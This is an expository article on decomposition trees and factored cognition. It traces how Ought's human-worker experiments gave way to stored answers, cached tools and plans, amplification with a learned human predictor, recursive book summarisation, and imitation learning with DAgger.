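# Replacing human workers with language models in decomposition trees

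## What a worker does in a decomposition tree, and why people were replaced

A decomposition tree is a way to answer a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones. Separate workers take the smaller questions, split them again if needed, and pass their answers back up until the original question has an answer. Each question, together with the work on it, is a node. The worker is whoever or whatever acts at a node. It can be a person, a stored answer, a model that imitates people, or a call to a general-purpose language model.

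Factored cognition is the idea of solving a hard task by breaking it into many small, mostly independent ones. Ought, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, began a project on it in 2018. It intended the workers to be people, but it was interested in machine learning from the start. A model can learn to deliberate from examples only if somebody has recorded the deliberation, and Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives this as the reason for dividing thought into small, explicit steps. A person who works on a narrow task in a narrow window leaves a record of what they saw and did.

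Most such trees now use language models instead of people as workers, but their structure is much the same as in 2018. For example, *Spine* (2026) describes how the coding agents Codex and Claude Code can both hand sub-tasks to child agents and collect the results.

### One multiplication, four workers

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates the method with the question "What is 351 × 5019?" The worker who receives it asks three sub-questions, and a different worker answers each.

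| Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is 300 × 5019? | 1,505,700 |
| What is 50 × 5019? | 250,950 |
| What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019? | 1,761,669 |

The top worker calculates the easy part, 1 × 5019, without help, and then correctly replies 1,761,669. The worker who multiplied 300 by 5019 never saw the number 351 and did not need to.

The workspace is everything a worker can see at a node: the question, any notes, and the sub-questions asked so far with their answers. An action is a single move in that workspace, such as asking a sub-question, editing the notes or sending a reply. The worker policy is the rule that maps each workspace to an action. In Ought's 2018 scheme this rule has no memory, so the same workspace leads to the same action regardless of what the worker did earlier. The transition function takes a workspace and an action and produces the next workspaces. If the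 action is asking a sub-question, it produces two: the parent's workspace, which now holds a reference to the sub-question, and a new workspace for whoever answers it.

In symbols, the worker policy is a function π from workspaces to actions, and the transition function T takes a workspace w and an action to a set of new workspaces. One step of work turns w into T(w, π(w)), and the tree grows by repeating that step. The person appears only inside π. Software can handle T from the beginning, so replacing a human worker means putting a different π into the same machinery. (Real people and language models both vary from one try to the next, so strictly π gives a probability for each action.)

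Pointers also keep the tasks small. A pointer is a label that stands for data the worker has not opened. Without pointers, nobody could ask a question about a book, because the question would have to contain the whole book. With them, a worker can receive "Summarize the book #1", open the first few sentences, and pass the rest on unread. Ought points out that a system with sub-questions and pointers is computationally universal, meaning it can in principle carry out any algorithm. So if such a tree fails on a problem, it is because the workers did not find the right procedure through short, local steps, not because the system could not carry it out.

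The other device is the budget, which keeps the tree finite by capping how much work a node may use. A worker who asks a sub-question assigns it part of the node's budget, and the node's budget then shrinks by whatever the sub-question used.

### Amplification and HCH

Ought asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 very fast assistants, each a copy of the reader with 15 minutes of their own. This is an example of amplification, which makes an agent more capable by letting it delegate to copies of itself. The step can be repeated by giving each assistant 100 assistants. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano named the limit of this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of copies who can do the same, with no cap on the number of calls.

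Nobody could staff even a modest version of this. One person, 100 assistants, 10,000 assistants of assistants and a million below them make 1,010,101 workers. If each works for 15 minutes, one question takes about 252,500 hours, or some 126 years of full-time work. Large trees made sense to Ought because it did not expect to run them with people. Its *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* notes that very expensive strategies become useful once machine learning takes over the labour.

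### What the design asks of a worker

For simplicity, the same document assumes that workers are motivated to help, that each is available for a short time, say 15 minutes, and then leaves for good, and that all have the same background knowledge. Its imaginary worker, H, studied computer science, sits at a terminal, receives a piece of text and types an answer before the time runs out. H is therefore a function from text to text that an algorithm can call any number of times. Ought said the short time limit was mainly to prepare for applying machine learning later.

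A worker who asks a sub-question has to wait for the answer. If the clock keeps running, the entire tree below has to finish within the worker's 15 minutes. If the clock stops, the worker gets extra time to think. Ought preferred to stop the clock and give the workspace to somebody else once the answer came back. Several people may then handle one node in turn, with nothing passing between them except what is on the page, so this approach has to assume that workers are interchangeable.

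After its first experiments, Ought concluded that it wanted a mostly persistent group of participants who could get better at decomposing questions and agree on norms. This is close to the opposite of using workers who leave after 15 minutes and never return. A parallel project called Relay dropped the tree and had people work on a programming puzzle one after another, for ten minutes each, with only notes to connect them. Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, solving 4 of them. That result is hard to interpret because some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone with unlimited time.

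In a later experiment, each participant saw one step of a short argument about a movie review and judged whether the step was valid. The participants disagreed a lot, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. When people act differently given the same workspace, they don't share a single worker policy, and the answer at the root depends on who was assigned to each workspace.

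### What trees of people cost

Ought was slow to try trees with many people. By July 2018, it had run only informal tests in which one person did the whole breakdown, and it planned to delay extensive experiments until its software could reuse stored answers (Ought, 2018). It ended up running those experiments without any automation.

Over two months in late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, a web app that showed each participant one workspace at a time. Each session had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. The sessions took about 50 hours of people's time in total, part of it spent discussing strategy. Nearly all of them used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and workers generally had 90 seconds per workspace.

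Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the tree at least 1 to 2 hours. The tree therefore took at least six times as long, and the increase in total labour may well have been larger, because several people worked at once. Most questions needed more than a one-hour session, so participants finished only a few of those they tried. Ought believed they could have solved many or all of them with more time. That may be right, but it can't be established from these sessions, which Ought described as practice in how to run such experiments.

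Some of the overhead came from the set-up. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limits on how much text a worker could read and write, such as 400 characters for each. It also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited budgets, who directly answered the sub-questions that seemed least informative. An oracle replaces an entire branch of the tree, so the first substitutes for ordinary workers in these experiments were other people.

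In March 2019 Ought changed the task from building up an answer from parts to judging which of two given answers was better, which it called factored evaluation. The judge could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the full text, in this case a music review. Two experts had read it, one honest and one trying to mislead. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question opened a new node, where another judge chose between another pair of expert answers.

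Ought had hoped this approach would avoid very large trees, but it did not. Ought's extreme example was a tree that ran for over two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments among 22 participants, and never produced an answer at the root. There were so many assignments partly because every node needed two experts and a judge, and much of the two months presumably went to waiting for people to become available. An unfinished tree gives no evidence about whether the strategy works, even if the individual steps were good. Ought's remedy was a version of the game in which the two experts agreed to explore just one path down the tree.

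Mistakes further increased the labour required. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question, and one mistake could let the dishonest expert win. Ought therefore looked into giving the same sub-task to several people and taking a vote, which multiplies the labour at every node where it is used. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were together working over 150 hours a week. Ought ended the factored evaluation experiments at the end of that year.

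### The plan to automate the participants

Ought always planned to replace these people with models. In its October 2019 update, it wrote that it mostly used human participants because machine learning was not yet advanced enough for open-ended reasoning. It would automate their work incrementally, until models produced the decompositions, the expert answers and the evaluations.

The plan it had outlined in 2018 began with memoization, which reuses a stored action when an identical workspace recurs. The next step was a human predictor, a model that learns from traces to predict what a person would do in a new workspace and abstains when its confidence is low.

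Neither is enough for the very large trees. If automation takes over 90% of all actions, the human work falls tenfold. The same amount of human work then covers a tree about three levels deeper if every question splits in two, but only half a level deeper if every question splits into a hundred. Going deeper requires distillation, which replaces whole branches with a single fast model trained to give the answers that a slow tree would give. Christiano's scheme, iterated distillation and amplification, repeats this in rounds. In each round, a person still acts at the top of the tree, taking one step with many calls to the current model, which is the amplification. A new model then learns to reproduce what the person and the old model did together.

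The actual replacement was less gradual, because general-purpose language models became good enough to act as workers without any traces from Ought's participants. By October 2022, Ought had released ICE, a programming library for composing language model calls, and was using it in its own research assistant, Elicit (Ought, 2022).

In theory, models meet the 2018 assumptions better than people did. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train a single model to act at every node of a tree it generates itself, with a fresh context for each sub-agent. This makes the workers almost literally interchangeable, which Ought had to pretend its participants were. Sibling agents in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) share no memory and cannot communicate, much like the participants in Ought's isolated workspaces.

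The likeness is limited because each of those siblings is a complete agent with its own tools and planning loop, and it can do much more at one node than H could in 15 minutes. A language model also brings enormous background knowledge to every node, however little the workspace contains.

### Two questions about the swap

Once a model is used at the nodes, we can ask whether the tree still gives good answers at a reasonable cost, and whether its results are evidence about a tree of people. It is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

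For the first, a worker need not resemble a person. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each model call a single move of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about shifting disks between pegs, and took a vote at every move. The system made more than a million moves without a mistake. They recommend against giving agents human-sized roles, because tiny roles make better use of what is machine-like in a language model. This is strong evidence that a finely divided process can be reliable. But the experimenters decided in advance what counted as a step, so the run did not test whether workers can find a good way to split a problem, which Ought's participants struggled to do.

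The second question depends on why a tree succeeded or failed. In a 2019 talk, Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, divided the difficulties of delegation into three groups. Some are specific to people, who know different things and care about more than their pay. Others are specific to machines, such as the choice of training data. The third group is common to both, and Ought's experiments with people focused on it so that the lessons would carry over to future models. Drawing conclusions about people from a tree run on models reverses that inference, and it is valid only for results that come from the shared difficulties.

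The multiplication example shows that a tree of models can get the right answer without behaving like a tree of people. A current model may well answer 1,761,669 at the root without asking any sub-questions. That is correct, but it is no evidence that people who cannot do the multiplication alone could do it by splitting it up. A model that made the same slips as a hurried person would be less accurate, but it would better predict how a human tree behaves. An answer key is enough to check whether a tree works, but checking whether it behaves like a tree of people requires running at least a few trees with people in them, at roughly the prices Ought paid.

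## Reusing stored human answers

Memoization came first in Ought's plan because it needs no machine learning, only a table that pairs each workspace with the action somebody took there. An early working version is Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line program for recursive question-answering from 2018. Whenever a node needs an action, the procedure is:

1. Look up the current workspace in the table.
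2. If the table has an entry for it, take the stored action without showing the workspace to anybody.
3. If there is no entry, show the workspace to a person and wait for an action.
4. Store the new action under that workspace.

The transition function then carries out the action, and the procedure repeats on each resulting workspace. People act once for each distinct workspace in the tree, however many nodes the tree has.

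A stored action can be reused only if the workspace matches exactly, so the saving depends on how often the same workspace recurs. If questions include the full text of a list, workers counting the items in "7, 3, 9" and "4, 1, 8" see different workspaces, and the action stored for one can't be reused for the other. Using pointers in place of the full text avoids this problem.

### One stored action for many inputs

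In Patchwork, opening a pointer is a separate action. If a worker acts without opening a pointer, the action can't have depended on what the pointer contained, so the worker would have done the same whatever was there. Ought illustrates this with the length of a list, using two finished workspaces, one for a non-empty list and one for an empty list. Split into single steps, these workspaces give six stored actions.

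| What the worker sees | Stored action |
|---|---|
| What is the length of list #1? | Ask "Is #1 empty?" |
| The same, with the answer "Yes" | Reply 0 |
| The same, with the answer "No" | Ask "What is the remainder of list #1?" |
| The same, with the remainder as #2 | Ask "What is the length of list #2?" |
| The same, with that length as #3 | Ask "What is 1 + #3?" |
| The same, with the sum as #4 | Reply #4 |

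The fourth action makes the table work for lists of any length because it opens a new node. If each workspace starts numbering its pointers from #1, the new node's question is again "What is the length of list #1?", which already has an entry in the table. A list of 1,000 items takes 5,002 actions at the nodes with length questions, and people supply six of them.

The sub-questions about emptiness, remainders and sums need their own entries. Answers to sums are harder to reuse, because somebody has to open #3 to add 1 to it, and "1 + 6" and "1 + 7" are different workspaces. A list of 1,000 items could therefore still need up to 1,000 human additions, unless people also break addition down into digits and carries.

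### Affable and the lambda calculus

Ought tested how far this reuse can go with Affable, which Derek Elkins wrote in Haskell as the successor to Patchwork. His test case was the lambda calculus, a small formal language whose programs can only define functions and apply them to arguments, but can still express any computation. In its notation, λx.x is the function that returns its argument.

Elkins asked Affable "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for two small expressions, and answered by hand, following a standard step-by-step method called the CEK machine. The method keeps track of the expression in hand, the values of the variables so far, and the work still to do. The two expressions were:

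- (λx.x)(λy.y), which evaluates to λy.y
- (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), which evaluates to λw.w

After that, the stored actions were enough to evaluate every later expression without him. These included programs that loop forever and exponentiation with numbers encoded as functions.

Two examples were enough, presumably because together they cover every kind of workspace the method can produce. In the shorter expression, x is the most recently assigned variable when the evaluator needs it. In the longer one, y was assigned after x, so the evaluator has to look past y to find x. Any other expression repeats these steps in a different order.

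Affable can also export its stored actions as fairly readable Haskell code, and Elkins checked the evaluator by reading that code. This is an advantage of a table over a trained model, because a reader can work out from a short program what it will do in every case, while test runs can't cover all future expressions.

Elkins already knew the method and only had to demonstrate it, so this result does not show that two examples could automate reasoning in general. Once the evaluator exists, it can run any program without human help, but somebody still has to write the program, which is the hard part for an open-ended question. In a 2018 talk, Ought left open whether the worker policy for such questions could be a lookup table, or whether it would span so many domains that only machine learning could imitate it. Ought stored no actions for reuse in its group experiments and gave no figure for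 how often ordinary human workspaces recur.

### Why automating 90% of actions is not enough

Suppose every question splits in two and each node takes one action. A tree with 20 levels then has 2^20 − 1 nodes, or about 1.05 million. If stored actions cover 90% of them, people must still handle about 105,000. At five minutes each, that would take about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person.

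If stored actions cover a share *a* of the nodes and each question splits into *b* subquestions, people can complete a tree log_b(1/(1 − *a*)) levels deeper with the same amount of work. In a binary tree, that is about 3.3 more levels if stored actions cover 90% of the nodes and 6.6 if they cover 99%. To keep human work under 100 hours, stored actions would have to cover about 99.89% of a 20-level tree and 99.9999% of a 30-level tree.

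This calculation assumes that a fixed share of workspaces is new, however large the tree gets. That assumption fails for counting a list, where the human share shrinks as the list grows. The limit applies to work that keeps bringing up new material, such as Ought's example of workers examining every possible sub-phrase of a paragraph.

Even if the table covered every node, software would still have to step through all of them, and a deep enough tree has too many. Whole subtrees must therefore be removed. One way to do this is to store each question with its final answer, so that the tree below it runs only once. Programmers call this dynamic programming. For example, each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it. A tree that finds the 30th by splitting all the way down to the 0th and 1st has about 2.7 million nodes but only 31 different questions.

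Reusing stored answers works when identical sub-questions recur. A subtree that nobody has run before needs a model that can predict its answer, and distillation trains such a model.

### What storage does to errors

If the person who handled the empty list had replied 1 instead of 0, every length the tree reported would be one too high, because a stored answer is reused whenever the same workspace comes up again.

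Memoization need not change the average error rate. If people make this slip 2% of the time and a live worker handles each list, about 2% of lists come out wrong. With memoization, there is a 98% chance that none do and a 2% chance that all do. Asking again doesn't help, because the lookup returns the same action. But memoization makes it practical to check an entry before storing it. Three people can spend five minutes each on a workspace that will come up a million times, whereas a vote among three people at every node triples the work for the entire tree.

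Memoization also settles disagreements between workers arbitrarily, because the first worker to see a workspace sets the action for everyone after. Running the tree again gives an identical result because it reuses the same sample from a range of possible human responses, so the repetition isn't evidence of reliability. A memoized tree is therefore weaker evidence about a tree of people than its size suggests. Every action in it came from a person, but one person may have supplied the actions for thousands of nodes. That person may also have been a beginner, and the table would preserve their first attempts.

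Software that reuses stored actions will also loop forever if an action leads back to an earlier workspace, whereas a person would probably notice the repetition. Patchwork explicitly checks for such loops. A budget that shrinks with every step would prevent them more simply, but Ought pointed out that showing the budget makes otherwise identical workspaces differ, so far fewer match. It suggested rounding the displayed budget, hiding it behind a pointer, or replacing exact lookup with a predictor that treats similar workspaces as the same.

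Such a predictor would be useful for much more than budgets. A person would read "What is the length of list #1?" and "How many items does #1 contain?" as the same question, but the table stores them as separate entries. Looser matching would let the system reuse one answer for both, but it could also return an action that was right for a different question. Ought wanted very few of these errors, because even a low rate could set off a sequence of inappropriate actions. Nobody had built such a system in 2018, but researchers have since measured the problem in language-model systems.

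### Stored tools and skills

Most of these systems store a model's output rather than a person's actions, and they store larger units than a single action. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a Python function for each of six types of problem, using three worked examples and three more for testing. The cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo then only had to translate each new question into a call to that function. Like Ought's pointers, the function's arguments let one piece of stored work cover every value they can take.

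On a task about scheduling meetings, using the function raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 18.9% to 100%, while GPT-4 reasoning without it got 55.6%. Once the function existed, each further question cost less than a fifteenth of the GPT-4 price. Current models would solve these puzzles much more easily, but paying once for a reusable procedure can still make later questions cheaper.

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 79.7% on a logical deduction task with the function, which was stored as code, but 36.8% when Cai and colleagues instead gave it written-out reasoning from GPT-4. The function did not help GPT-4 on the same task, where it scored 86.6% with the function and 88.8% without it.

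Another model, the dispatcher, selected which stored function to use. It selected correctly for 95% of questions and was 96% accurate at detecting whether a question needed a new function. If no function fitted, the design sent the question to a strong model or a human labeller and kept the result for building a future function, much as Patchwork falls back on a person. A 5% error rate seems high for a choice among six very different types of problem, and the functions in a larger library would be more alike.

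*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote short programs for tasks such as crafting a stone shovel, and the system added a program to its library only after a separate GPT-4 call judged that it had worked. For each new task, the system retrieved the five programs with the most similar descriptions and put them in the prompt. In a fresh world with unfamiliar tasks, the agent needed 19 rounds of prompting to make a diamond pickaxe, compared with 36 without the library, and 18 rather than 26 to make a compass. Each task was attempted only three times, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the library helped on all four tasks tested. This kind of retrieval is looser than memoization and also safer, because the model can ignore or rewrite the programs it receives.

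People still write many stored procedures by hand. In the open format *Agent Skills*, each skill is a folder of written instructions and, optionally, scripts. An agent loads a short description of each skill at the start, which works rather like a pointer, and opens the full instructions only when needed. People write most of these skills, according to *EvoSkill* (2026). Skills are probably now the most common way to replace a person in a tree of models with a stored human answer, although the person writes a general procedure in advance and does not respond to a particular workspace.

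### Stored routines and plans

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao et al., 2024) indirectly compares routines written by models with routines written by people. A model extracted reusable routines from a web-browsing agent's successful runs, replacing details such as "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product name. On WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, the agent with these routines succeeded 35.5% of the time and took 5.9 steps on average. A comparable agent without them succeeded 15.0% of the time and took 7.9 steps. An earlier system with 14 workflows written by human experts succeeded 33.0% of the time. That system also differed from the agent in other ways, so its slightly lower score doesn't show that models write better routines than people.

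Since no person checked the runs, a model judged which had succeeded. It was sometimes wrong, so some faulty runs became stored routines. The agent also had trouble recognising when to depart from a routine that did not fit the current page.

The clearest failure came when the agent could run a stored routine as a single action. Typing "New York" into a flight-booking site often brings up a list of nearby airports. An agent running a stored sequence of clicks doesn't check the list, so it can't choose from it. Ought's version of memoization would have caught this, because the list would have produced a new workspace with no entry in the table. Storing a whole sequence under its starting point removes that check at every later step. The limit on 90% automation makes it necessary to store larger pieces of work, but these can go wrong partway through with nothing to stop them. Routines also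 go out of date. *MAGNET* (2026), which describes an agent that operates apps through their screens, calls this "workflow drift" and attributes it to application updates.

In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) tried to keep some flexibility by storing a plan and having a small model adapt it. In one example, a large model is asked for Costco's 2019 working capital ratio and plans to find current assets and current liabilities, then divide the first by the second. The system removes the company, year and figures from the plan and stores it under the keyword "working capital ratio". When a question about Best Buy in 2021 produces the same keyword, a small model fills in the template and another model looks up the new figures, which give an answer of 1.19.

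Across their tests, this halved the cost on average and kept 96.6% of the accuracy of a large model that always planned from scratch. On 200 questions about company accounts, they also varied how closely the keywords had to match.

| Match required | Questions that reused a plan | Total cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 0% | $4.03 | 91.0% |
| Identical keyword | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
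| Over 80% similar | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| Over 60% similar | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

Looser matching saved money but reduced accuracy, as Ought had feared. Much of the drop from 91.0% to 85.5% with identical keywords seems to have come from the weaker model that filled in the plan, and wrong plans were probably not the main cause. When Zhang and colleagues used a different small model to adapt the templates, accuracy rose to 90.0% and the cost fell to $1.66.

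The 46% is also far below the 90% in Ought's calculation. If a person had to handle every question without a stored plan, a 46% reuse rate would reduce the human work by a factor of about 1.9, which would not quite offset the doubling from one extra level in a binary tree. Some kinds of work may be more repetitive. *AgenticCache* (2026) describes strong regularities in the order of plans in tasks for embodied agents, and uses them to plan from a cache.

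### Wrong reuse of stored answers

A semantic cache returns a complete stored answer when a new question seems similar enough to an old one. It judges similarity by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (Merchant, Bhure and colleagues, 2026) tested one on questions about industrial equipment, with a small model as a second check on each match. Of 80 questions, 36 received a stored answer, typically about 32 times faster than running the full process. Nine of those 36 should not have matched anything, because the original questions they came from were not in the cache.

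One question was about tonnage readings for Chillers 6 and 9 in the first week of December 2020, but the cache returned the percentage load of Chiller 6 for June 2020. The sensor, the period and the set of machines were all wrong. However, the sentences had nearly the same structure, and the checking model scored the match at 0.97, above the threshold of 0.92.

A stricter threshold would not solve the problem. The same model scored genuine paraphrases from 0.5 to 0.95, so a threshold high enough to reject the chiller mistake would have rejected them too. The model was very small, and a larger one might do better. But Merchant and colleagues regard the problem as structural, because the embedding mostly captures the form of the question while the answer depends on its details.

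Relying on a similarity score means guessing that the differences don't matter, whereas with Ought's pointers, the record shows that the worker chose an action without looking at the hidden content.

Some questions can't safely use a stored answer even when the wording is identical, because the answer, such as the status of a work order, depends on when somebody asks. Ought had allowed for this in part by accepting stored results for sources such as Wikipedia only if the sources change slowly compared with the time needed to solve the problem. Merchant and colleagues bypassed the cache for questions about live conditions, and converted phrases such as "yesterday" into fixed dates before looking for a match. For the remaining errors, they propose extracting the machine, sensor and time window from each question and requiring an exact match on those, while leaving the rest of the wording flexible.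 That should prevent mistakes like the one about the chillers, provided the extraction step picks out every detail the answer depends on.

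## Training a model to imitate workers from recorded traces

A model trained on traces, unlike a stored answer, can act in workspaces that nobody has seen before, but it may not act there as a person would. Stuhlmüller (2017) proposed such a model in *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace*, the year before Ought began its project on factored cognition.

### Predicting the next action

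Stuhlmüller was interested in conversations that require reasoning, such as a doctor diagnosing a new patient. Most systems for automating dialogue learned to predict the next message from the transcript so far, but a transcript leaves out most of the reasoning. Between two sentences, the doctor may weigh several diagnoses, look up a drug and calculate a dose. A model trained only on transcripts has to infer these steps.

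His proposal, DALCA (Dialog Automation by Learning Cognitive Actions), gives the model a workspace of notes and has it predict the next change to them. The model can add, edit, move or delete a note, or wait for somebody else to act. Some notes go to the user as messages, but most only organise the work. The model learns a worker policy by training on workspaces paired with the action somebody took in each.

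Each prediction is then a much smaller step than a whole reply, and the notes already hold the results of earlier steps. People can also help with a single action where the model is weak. Stuhlmüller still expected the learning problem to be only "somewhat easier", and still very hard. Training data was also lacking, because large collections of conversations existed but nobody had recorded the workspaces behind them. He planned to set up a market that would reward a crowd of people for helpful actions. DALCA was a proposal without experiments, and it used one shared workspace rather than a tree.

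### The human predictor

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei ran the first two-model version of this idea on trees of questions. A person, H, splits questions and combines the answers. One model, X, learns to answer questions directly, and a second model, the human predictor H', learns to imitate H.

Given a question Q, H asks a sub-question Q₁ and X answers it with A₁. This happens k times, with k fixed in advance, and then H gives a final answer A. The transcript is:

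τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A)

H' learns to predict only the entries that H chose, which are the sub-questions and the final answer. The sub-answers come from X, and H' reads them as part of the workspace.

For example, suppose σ is a rule that shuffles 64 elements, and the question is where element x ends up after 10 shuffles. H asks where x ends up after 5 shuffles, and X replies y. H then asks where y ends up after 5 shuffles, X replies z, and H answers z. To imitate H, the predictor has to learn to halve the number of shuffles and copy each answer into the right place. It never receives the whole of σ. X has to learn to give z directly, which is harder.

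Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers sampled questions with help from X, and the system stores the transcripts.
2. H' trains on those transcripts.
3. H' answers many more questions with help from X, and the system stores each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on those questions and answers.

The third process produces training data for X without using any more of H's time. The fourth is distillation. As X improves, each round of sub-questions replaces a deeper tree.

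H' has to keep training throughout because changes in X affect which workspaces come up, though not the right action in each one. At first X answers at random, so H receives mostly useless sub-answers. In these experiments H replied "?" whenever the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. A predictor trained only on early transcripts would presumably learn to reply "?" often and have few examples of good sub-answers being combined.

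Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five tasks.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is x after k shuffles? | Do half the shuffles twice, plus one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of variable x? | Look up how x depends on y and z, then ask for both | 6,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the group that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
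| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first stop on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

The amplification scheme needed at most tens of thousands of queries to H to learn these tasks, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correctly answered examples. The scheme needed fewer because splitting a problem is a much simpler skill than solving it. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation.

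In all five tasks, H was a hand-written algorithm rather than a person, so the query counts measure how much data it takes to copy a short program that applies the same rule every time. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose real tasks or whether a model could learn messy real decompositions. Ought's participants often disagreed about the same workspace, and learning a range of human responses would take far more examples than learning one rule. The tasks were also easy at the bottom of the tree, because H could ask certain basic questions, such as where x is after one shuffle, and always get the correct answer.

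### GPT-2 and human decompositions

In 2019 Ought tried to automate decomposition in ordinary language by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model by current standards. One system worked on Complex Web Questions, a dataset of questions such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" GPT-2 split each question, Google supplied answers to the parts, and the system combined the answers. It answered about 30% correctly.

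Ought also began its own dataset of estimation questions, with human decompositions for a model to learn from. To estimate the number of cells in a tiny frog, for example, a person asks for the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells, then divides the first by the second. On questions held back from training, the model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time.

These two figures measure different things. The 30% depends on the split, on Google, and on combining the results. The 15% measures agreement with a particular person, and probably understates how many of the model's steps were useful. For example, dividing the frog's mass by the mass of a cell would work just as well, but would presumably count as a mismatch.

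Ought called the results weak initial evidence that fine-tuning on decompositions might be promising. GPT-2 learned the estimation task only when the data had a rigid format. Ought chose that format partly by measuring how the model's error fell with more data. On small decomposition tasks, Ought found a power law, in which each halving of the error requires multiplying the amount of data by a constant factor. If that factor were 10, halving the error twice would take 100 times as many human decompositions. A format with a smaller factor can therefore save a lot of human work.

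### Summarising books from human feedback

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI ran a much larger experiment with people. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained models from the GPT-3 family to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued upward until one summary covered the book. The model learned only how to answer at a node, because the program made every split.

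People supplied two kinds of training data. In a demonstration, a person wrote the summary for one node, and the summariser learned to predict what they wrote, which is called behaviour cloning. In a comparison, a person chose the better of two summaries written by the summariser. A separate reward model learned to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

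At nodes above the bottom level, people worked from summaries written by models, because producing them by hand would have been too expensive. A model had therefore filled most of their workspaces, as it had for H in the amplification scheme.

Working on single nodes saved a lot of time. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one node took. In the time people spent on about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, they could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

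People who had read the whole books rated more than 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, and more than 15% of them 5 out of 7. But on average, the summaries were much worse than those written by people. They also scored lower than the model's work on any single node task, because the final summary contains mistakes from every level.

Some of those mistakes came from the narrow workspaces. In one chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the heroine to dance. The model was given only the passage where he asks for her hand, and it summarised this as a proposal of marriage. A person who saw only that passage might have made the same mistake, so better imitation would not necessarily fix it.

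Training caused other problems. Each round changed the summaries the model wrote, so the nodes above received text unlike their training data. Wu and colleagues did not measure this effect systematically, but they trained the lower nodes first because of it. They found that more training at the bottom generally improved summaries one level up. Training on the whole tree worked no better than training on the first small part of it. One possible reason is that people agreed less when they worked from less coherent summaries. If so, human feedback was least reliable near the top, where errors had accumulated.

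### Errors in workspaces that no person produced

A model trained on recorded traces learns from workspaces that people reached, but when it acts alone, its mistakes lead it to workspaces the traces don't include. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has T steps, and the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε in situations the expert would have reached. A mistake at step t may lead somewhere unfamiliar, where the remaining T − t steps all go wrong too. The expected damage from that step is then about ε(T − t), and adding this up over all the steps gives about εT²/2. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general bound. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then:

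cost of imitator ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

In one cited example, each output depends on the one before. With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, the example's formula gives about 1.9 expected mistakes. The figure would be 0.2 if each mistake affected only its own step.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the imitator on the expert's traces.
2. Let it act, and record the situations it reaches.
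3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

The expert now demonstrates how to recover from the imitator's mistakes. With enough rounds, the bound becomes:

cost of imitator ≤ cost of expert + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate on the situations collected during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

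In a decomposition tree, u depends partly on the budget. A worker who receives a nonsensical sub-answer can ask again if any budget is left, but even a perfect expert can't recover if a bad sub-question has used it all.

The amplification scheme of Christiano and colleagues solves part of this problem. H keeps acting in workspaces that contain X's latest mistakes, so H' learns how to respond to them. But H asks all the sub-questions in those transcripts, so none of them shows what to do after H' has asked a bad one. This probably mattered little in their experiments, because each question took only 3 to 10 calls to H', but it could matter a lot at nodes with dozens of actions.

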